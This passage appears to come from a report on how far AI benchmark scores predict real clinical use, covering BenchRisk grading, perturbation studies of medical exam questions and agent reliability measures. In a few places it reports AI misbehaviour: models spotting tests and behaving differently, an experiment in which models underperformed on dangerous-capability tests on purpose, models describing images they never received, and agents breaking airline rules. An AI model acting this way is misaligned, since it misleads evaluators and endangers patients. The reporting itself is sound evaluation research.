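*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines how a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to deploy a model, which is closer to the problem a clinic faces. Its grading system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways this could happen and 196 precautions against them. For example, a benchmark might define its task too broadly for any set of questions to cover, or present its scores in a chart that users misread.

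Each of these failures has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce it. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like makes it easier to tune a model to the questions, and this has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

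McGregor and colleagues convert the points to a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. Longevity is how well the benchmark resists leaks and training for the test. Correctness is freedom from bias, comprehensiveness is how fully the benchmark covers its claimed subject, consistency is freedom from random variation, and intelligibility is how well users can understand the result.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehen-siveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
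|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28 | 53 | 24 | 65 | 44 | 43 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 28 | 54 | 24 | 65 | 39 | 42 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| BIG-bench | 22 | 46 | 24 | 43 | 39 | 35 |

AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose makers intend it to inform business decisions, had the highest mean score of the 26 benchmarks. Someone who worked on BenchRisk also helped write AILuminate. All three BIG-bench versions score only 24 on comprehensiveness, partly because there is no clear limit to what a test of general ability should cover. BIG-Bench Hard scores higher than the original BIG-bench mainly because it does better on consistency.

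These grades depend heavily on experts' judgement of how severe each failure is and how much each precaution helps. When five of these experts separately graded the same benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (0.53). A high grade means that the benchmark's makers took precautions, but nobody has yet shown that people who rely on highly graded benchmarks make better decisions.

BetterBench grades GPQA twice as high as MMLU, while BenchRisk's grades for the two differ by three points. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two systems' grades, which they attribute to the systems' different purposes. BetterBench rewards benchmark makers for publishing their questions, which researchers need, whereas BenchRisk rewards them for keeping the questions from AI developers.

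### The gap between testing and use

The second *International AI Safety Report* drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They write that tests often overstate usefulness because real tasks are more complex.

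In one study cited by the reviews, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so comparing the two versions by score would not have revealed the increase in errors.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This finding is harder to interpret because even an excellent system or a doctor would give some bad answers in that many conversations. To judge the models, a hospital would need to know how often they gave such answers and how that compares with the care patients would otherwise get.

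Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and may behave differently when they detect a test. A developer could deliberately make a model score badly. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted leading models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless abilities.

The report covers research published before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Better models don't necessarily close the gap between test results and actual performance, because a test can predict performance poorly at any level of ability. Tests can also underestimate models, as the hidden tests that rejected correct code did.

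### How far better construction helps

Benchmark makers can repair many of these faults. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. They advise makers to define the ability precisely, choose items that represent the whole task, keep some items in reserve to detect contamination, report uncertainty and study the errors. Reuel and colleagues point out that many improvements take little time, even for existing benchmarks. AI can also help with this work. OpenAI reports that models can now inspect questions, answer keys and failed attempts in a depth that was impractical on a large scale until recently.

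These are good reasons not to dismiss static benchmarks altogether. But SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version of SWE-bench, still had flaws. In 2024 engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three experts on each, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI says the new benchmark was a strong signal of progress at first, but dozens of faulty answer keys had survived the review, and publishing the problems and their solutions left them open to contamination.

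Eriksson and colleagues doubt that the proposed remedies have solved the problem, because it is unclear how well the remedies work or how widely people use them, and MMLU remains in use despite years of criticism. They conclude that benchmarks can't be the main source of the safety assurances policymakers want. This conclusion bears on the EU's AI Act, which expects benchmarks to help judge the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

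Better questions and more accurate answer keys would improve MedQA as an exam, but its makers would still need evidence from clinics to know what a score predicts there. Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to supply that evidence by testing benchmarks against their own patient records. This could show whether models with higher MedQA scores also diagnose past patients more accurately, although the records would contain only what clinicians asked about and wrote down.

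## Experiments that alter the questions

When a model picks the right diagnosis in an exam question, it may have reasoned through the case, remembered the question, or noticed that the right option was longer than the others. Because all three earn the same point, researchers tell them apart by keeping the model fixed, changing the question in a way that they know in advance should affect the answer or leave it the same, and measuring how much the score changes. They call such a change to the question a perturbation.

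### Changing one thing at a time

In an invented exam question, a 62-year-old woman has had chest pain for 40 minutes. An image of her electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows the typical pattern of a heart attack. The answer options are heart attack, inflammation around the heart, a blood clot in the lung, and acid reflux.

| Change | Example | What a competent answer would do |
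|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "Her chest began to hurt 40 minutes ago" | Stay the same |
| Remove needed information | Leave out the ECG | Point out that the ECG is missing |
| Change the options | Replace "heart attack" with "none of the other answers" | Choose "none of the other answers" |
| Add irrelevant detail | Mention that her brother has shingles | Stay the same |

A harder version of the last test adds something misleading, such as a false note that chest pain in women never comes from the heart.

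If $g$ answers out of $n$ go from wrong to right after the change and $l$ go from right to wrong, the score moves by

$$\Delta = \frac{g - l}{n}.$$

When researchers alter a benchmark's questions, the score can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Researchers have to check that their edits didn't make the questions harder or the answer key wrong.

### Medical questions without their images

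In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a set of such experiments by Microsoft researchers, *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The figures below come from its preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), and the models and figures in the published version may differ. For the preprint, the researchers tested six models on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the medical journal *JAMA* that pair a short written case with images such as X-rays or photographs of skin. Several tests used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image.

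The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after each change. It omits the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which scored below 40% even with the images.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, 1,141 JAMA questions | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Image removed, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
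| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
| Options shuffled, with image | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
| Options shuffled, without image | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
| Wrong options replaced, with image | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 58.9 → 85.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
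| Wrong options replaced, without image | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 33.7 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| Image swapped, 40 questions | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 76.7 → 52.5 | 71.7 → 37.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

The written case often contains enough to settle the diagnosis, so the small drops on JAMA aren't damning by themselves. The results on the 175 questions are more worrying, because four of the models scored 34% to 38% without the image, while guessing among five options would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is what a clinic would want, although it would rank last on a leaderboard.

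Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. With the image, this made the questions much easier, as one would expect. Without it, scores fell to about chance. The other models must have been getting help from the original options, either because they had memorized them or perhaps because exam writers tend to surround the right diagnosis with similar ones.

Shuffling the answer options had much less effect. Without the image, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points (ten of 175 questions), which Gu and colleagues interpret as reliance on the order of the answers. But with the image, it gained 4.6 points. They suggest that gain may be due to chance, and the loss could be partly due to chance too.

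In the last test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5 then answered correctly only about half the time. The new images may have been harder to read, as they acknowledge, and 40 questions is a small sample. Still, four of the five models lost between 24 and 34 points.

When a model answers correctly without the needed image, the question can't have tested whether it reads images, and the model gave a diagnosis when it should have asked for the picture. Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour without that instruction. When asked about missing images in 20 categories, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average.

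Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images. Its answers leaned towards disease, and common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, a doctor would notice at once, but a patient or nurse reading such an answer from the model could not tell from it that the model had received no picture.

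### How models learn shortcuts

Models learn shortcuts because training rewards any clue that works on the training data, whether or not it will work elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the animal stands on grass or sand. The chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs were the same kind of clue.

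Asadi and colleagues showed how much shortcuts can raise benchmark scores. They took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Some of the clues are ones that students also use on multiple-choice exams. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of medical image questions. A group of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. In 306 questions where the right option was noticeably longer or more specific, the researchers had a model edit the options so that the right one no longer stood out. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the models chose the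 edited wrong options 9.5 points more often. In another group of questions, toning down wrong options that contained giveaway words such as "always" and "never" lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid, so bad editing probably explains little of these drops.

Wang and colleagues then compiled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues. Without the image, models answered only 5.2% correctly. This is lower than blind guessing would normally produce, presumably because the selection favoured questions that models had already got wrong without the image.

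Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test questions often come from the same source as the training data, so the same clues work in both. Researchers have often found that models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that benchmarks with this pattern are unsuitable for judging safety-critical uses because they lack the misleading clues that a model should ignore. A model that relies on chest drains could score higher on such a benchmark than one that doesn't, and still miss more undiagnosed patients.

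### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 where the new option was correct. All six models scored lower on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

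Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions. This is probably too strict, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every diagnosis on offer, which can be harder than recognising a good one. A model may also have learned from other exams that this option is seldom right. Doctors might do worse on the altered questions too, but the experiment didn't include any.

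A later experiment suggests that the wording of the option matters a good deal. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, removed the right answer from difficult JAMA cases and gave 17 models a way to avoid the three wrong ones. GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it read "None of the above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% when it read "I need assistance". The three wrong diagnoses were the same each time, so these differences can't come from what the model knows about the disease. A clinic would want a model in that position to ask for help, which was the option GPT-5.2 chose least often. Guo and colleagues also found that, within several model families, larger models had a wider gap between how well they found the right answer and how well they rejected a set of wrong ones.

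In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the answer options and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in September 2026. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether they matched the key. Some of the drop presumably comes from questions that have several defensible answers when no options are given. Google's MedGemma models, which are specialised for medicine, had the two largest drops.

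In the same experiment, Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorisation by showing the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. The test is rough, because a model may infer a question from unusual options or fail to reproduce one it has seen, but it is evidence against the idea that high medical scores are mostly remembered answers.

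### Rewording and misleading detail

Rewording seems to hurt performance less than the other changes. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that one kind of rewording had a small average effect. That rewording did cause trouble in a MedQA question where it changed the names of diagnostic tests and the terms in the answers, which apparently made it harder to match the question to the options.

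A false statement can do much more harm. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Sentences presented as coming from an authority, such as a clinical guideline, did the most damage and overturned 69.5% of the answers that had been right. Clinical reviewers found that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of a sample of the altered questions, so changing the answer may have been reasonable in some of the rest.

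At the settings tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.5% on the original questions and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3%. The false sentence overturned 65.0% of Gemini's right answers and 36.1% of GPT-5.4's. A hospital that chose the model with the higher original score would have picked the one that was much easier to mislead.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a true sentence for the right option and a false one for each wrong option. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences. But 18.7% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The average held steady because the true sentence helped models with questions they had previously missed. A clinic that looked only at the two averages would conclude that the extra sentences made no difference.

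### Easy questions, over and over

Humanity's First Exam tests consistency on questions that need no expertise. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts about silly mistakes by leading models, sorted them by the skill involved, and then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. They kept a question only if people would find it easy, a failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They built a family of four questions around each one they kept, making 136 families. The other three questions in each family change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest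 Questions*.

The five best models averaged 85.8% for consistent answers, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Much of the drop from their single-attempt scores is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, since $0.97^4 \approx 0.885$. The lower figure reflects the effect of a 3% error rate over repeated use more than a hidden defect.

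These five models could also solve every family at least some of the time, so they were inconsistent rather than incapable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, even on easy requests. The benchmark also can't show whether a model that miscounts mugs will misread an X-ray.

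### Results on newer models

Developers have since released successors to most of the models in the Gu and Bedi experiments, so the exact scores are out of date. Some of the weaknesses have probably shrunk. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the Bedi experiment, lost 9 and 16 points when the right answer was removed, while the others lost at least 26. On Humanity's First Exam, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 7.6 points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. Small changes also seem to hurt recent models only a little. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, averaged 88.7% on multi-turn science tasks and 83.2% after perturbation.

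Other weaknesses lasted well into 2026. GPT-5.2 still chose a wrong diagnosis in about half of the JAMA cases with no right answer, and a single false sentence changed many answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes described missing images more often than older ones did. None of these medical experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

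Training can reduce models' habit of describing missing images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, before training, several open models answered as if the picture supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases where it didn't. After training, the rate was between 3% and 18%. The trained models did best with blank images and worst with a wrong image of the right general kind. In a hospital, such an image might be another patient's X-ray, which is harder for staff to notice than a blank screen.

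The models' age also matters less when the questions are flawed. If the longest option is usually right, a better model won't fix that and may exploit it more readily.

### From a drop in score to a failure rate

A large drop after a perturbation is good evidence that a model was relying on something it shouldn't have needed, provided the edit was fair. To turn the drop into a failure rate, a clinic would have to know how often the same problem comes up in its own work. If a share $f_j$ of its cases has problem $j$, and that problem raises the error rate by $d_j$, the extra errors per case come to roughly

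$$\sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Suppose an image fails to upload in one case out of 500, and the system makes up a finding in 60% of those cases. That adds 1.2 errors per 1,000 cases. If patients' informal wording affects every case and raises the error rate by only two percentage points, it adds 20 errors per 1,000. The wording change looks trivial in an experiment, but it causes about 17 times as many errors.

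The sum is only approximate, because a real patient may write vaguely, forget the photograph and repeat a false claim from the internet all at once. Most of these experiments make one change at a time and don't measure such combinations. The rest of the deployed system also matters, since software can refuse to send a request when the image is missing, and a nurse may recognise a false guideline. Patients' questions also don't come with four answer options, so some of the changes that raise or lower exam scores have no direct equivalent in a clinic.

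A failure rate also means little unless we know how people do on the same cases, and few of these experiments included doctors. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* did, using medical questions designed to catch inflexible thinking. Five physicians averaged only 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, which is now old, got 52%.

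## Tests of agents and open-ended work

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a database, over many steps. A medical exam question ends when the model picks a diagnosis, but an agent in a clinic might read a patient's message, look up the record, book an appointment and send a reply. A mistake at any step can spoil the rest. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors, it will finish a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time.

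Besides questions and an answer key, a test of an agent needs tools, a starting state for the database and often a person for the agent to talk to. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that a failure may then come from an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up instead of a weak agent. For example, a task description might leave out a file path that the grading program expects, so the agent can pass only by guessing it.

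### τ-bench and GAIA

τ-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, who might want an earlier flight or a refund. The agent has a set of company rules and some tools for reading and changing the database of bookings. It passes if the database ends up in the expected state. An agent that changes the right booking without checking the caller's identity can therefore still pass.

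GAIA consists of questions that are easy for people but take an agent several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. Each answer is a short fact, which a program compares with an answer key. People typically get more than 90% right. The validation set has 165 questions with public answers, in three levels of difficulty that range from one or two steps to six or more.

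### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so it matters how many attempts a score allows. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts at the same task, and pass^k for the chance of success on all $k$. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ each time, independently, these are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

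Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a related measure, outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, it is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall figure is the average over all tasks.

Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth.

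| | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

In a clinic, both agents would get one request in ten wrong. B's failures are easier to manage, because the staff can find out which type of request it fails on and handle that type themselves. But repetition can sometimes correct A's failures. If A answers each request three times and the clinic takes the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 90% to about 97%, whereas B's stays at 90%. This only works when repeating the task is harmless, which rules out tasks such as issuing refunds.

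Measuring consistency takes many runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which makes inconsistent agents look somewhat better than they are. With five runs, agent A's measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Developers can also choose which run to publish. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) gives the results of eight GAIA runs by an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent averaged 41.6%, scored 47.6% in its best run, and solved 71.8% of tasks in at least one of the eight runs (pass@8). Only the average shows what a user should expect from one attempt. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a paper about a company's own agent, corrects a GAIA score of 77.6% that had mixed single attempts with the best of several runs.

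The same paper shows that a score can stay steady while the results on individual tasks change. On GAIA's easiest level, four complete runs solved 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 tasks, yet five tasks changed outcome between the two most similar runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports larger changes when 50 tasks were repeated under the same conditions, with between 18% and 46% of them coming out differently, depending on the model. Tasks recorded as successes tended to get worse results when repeated and those recorded as failures tended to get better ones, so the average over all tasks hardly changed.

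### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. Agents in ordinary use, with the randomness on, may be less consistent.

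Besides repeating every task, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made tools time out or return errors. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules.

The team borrowed its four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. The table lists the twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. It also compares two OpenAI models on τ-bench: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which came out about four months later. The figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

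| Dimension | Measure | A high score means that the agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | always passes or always fails a given task | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Mix of actions | uses the same kinds of action each time | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Order of actions | takes them in the same order | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| | Resources | uses similar amounts of time and money | 0.81 | 0.84 |
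| Robustness | Faults | keeps its accuracy when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | keeps it when data formats change | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Wording | keeps it when instructions are in other words | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | succeeds about as often as its confidence implies | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | is more confident when right than when wrong | 0.57 | 0.72 |
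| | Brier score | does well on both of these | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | breaks no rules | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Harm | does little damage when it breaks one | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose from 0.81 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, while accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%. Rabanser and colleagues describe the reliability gains over the whole two years as small, which seems a little harsh for τ-bench. GPT-5.5 closed about two fifths of the gap between GPT-5.2's reliability score and a perfect score, compared with about half of the gap for accuracy.

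Results on GAIA support their view more strongly. According to the project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The team suggests that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because agents use a fixed set of tools, whereas on GAIA they work on the open web.

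**Consistency** improved in some models. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows outcome consistency on GAIA rising from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.66 to 0.79 on τ-bench. Agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action than at taking them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The weakest agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA had an accuracy of 12.9% and tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84.

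Most models had nearly perfect robustness to tool faults, but the test may have been easy. The team's program triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the program then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before returning an error to the agent. If the experiments worked this way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$).

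Rewording did more harm, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 86% of its accuracy. That would lower its score from about 76% to 66%. Rewording had done little harm on average in medical exam questions, where the model still had a fixed list of options. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may start with the wrong web search and build every later step on it.

**Predictability** improved more clearly on τ-bench than on GAIA. Newer models are generally better calibrated, so their stated confidence is closer to how often they succeed. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the chance that the agent gave a higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Discrimination has generally improved in newer models on τ-bench, including the two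 in the table, but it has not clearly improved on GAIA. On GAIA it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%. If a clinic relied on the newer agent's confidence to choose which cases to send to a nurse, the selection would be close to random.

Only the Brier score counts towards overall reliability, and it depends partly on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, even though it would be no better at predicting which tasks it would fail. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore due to higher accuracy.

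### Why safety has its own score

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%, a large improvement in safety. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues combine how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the violations are:

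$$\text{Safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6, so its safety score is $1 - 0.064 \times 0.6 = 0.96$.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because a good average could hide a rare disaster. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so an agent can't make up for a safety failure with good results elsewhere. Suppose an agent behaves well on 99 tasks and does catastrophic harm on the hundredth, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score to about 0.85, even though no clinic would keep an agent that did catastrophic harm once in every hundred tasks.

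The safety score is still an average, and 0.99 also looks reassuring on its own. A buyer would learn more from the number of violations at each severity level. The scores also depend on grading by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the team lists human checks as future work.

### Work that experts have to grade

An agent can complete a GAIA or τ-bench task in many ways, but a program can check the result. No program can do this for a letter to a patient or a legal brief, which can be good in many ways. Some older measures count how many words a text shares with a model answer, but El Filali and Bedar object that this doesn't show whether the text is correct. They regard grading by experts as the best method but too slow and expensive for constant use. Developers therefore often have a language model grade the text and experts check its grading, though the language model's biases then affect the score.

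HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, and doctors wrote the marking criteria for each one. A reply might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance or lose points for a dangerous suggestion. A language model checks each reply against the criteria. OpenAI also reports worst-of-$k$ scores, which use the lowest score among $k$ replies to the same conversation. If four replies score 80 and a fifth scores 20, the average is 68 but the worst-of-5 score is 20. The worst-of-5 score is more useful to a clinic, since a patient may see only the bad reply.

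In HealthBench, the model under test writes one reply to a fixed conversation, so the benchmark can't show whether a patient would understand the advice, follow it or answer the model's next question.

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, covers office and professional work. People from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The main score is how often they judge the model's work to be as good or better. A model that loses by a small margin and one that loses because it invented a legal precedent get the same score for that comparison. The model also receives a complete assignment at the start, while people at work often have to find out what their client wants.

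### Faulty tasks and the software around the model

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26, some of the omitted tasks had answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's rules forbid it to cancel. An agent that followed the rules would have failed these tasks, which is a serious fault in a test of rule-following. Other omitted tasks were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

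These errors changed the scores considerably. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% on all 50 tasks (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 67.7% on the 26 sound ones (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), so it must have passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Errors in the answer key also make agents look overconfident, because an agent that is rightly sure of its answer gets marked wrong.

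Removing the faulty tasks leaves only 26. If these are a fair sample of what customers ask for, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash's 80.8% and GPT-5.5's 79.5% are effectively the same result.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. The scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens after an error. Its effect can be very large on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from the original code. The table gives the accuracy of two Anthropic models with three scaffolds. The figures come from Princeton University's *Claude Code*, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)*.

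| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model looks slightly worse than the older one with either of the first two scaffolds, but it is far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* explains that the Princeton team also corrected a few grading errors by hand and then declared the benchmark solved. Someone who had read only the earlier score of 42.2% would have badly underestimated the model.

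Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different reliability profiles. Their results therefore apply to each model in combination with its scaffold. A clinic that buys the same model inside another company's product should expect different results, and the company that hosts the model may also affect them. OpenRouter, a firm that passes users' requests on to many hosting companies, uses a successor to τ-bench to compare those hosts, as its *τ²-Bench* page describes.

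### Agents that recognise the test

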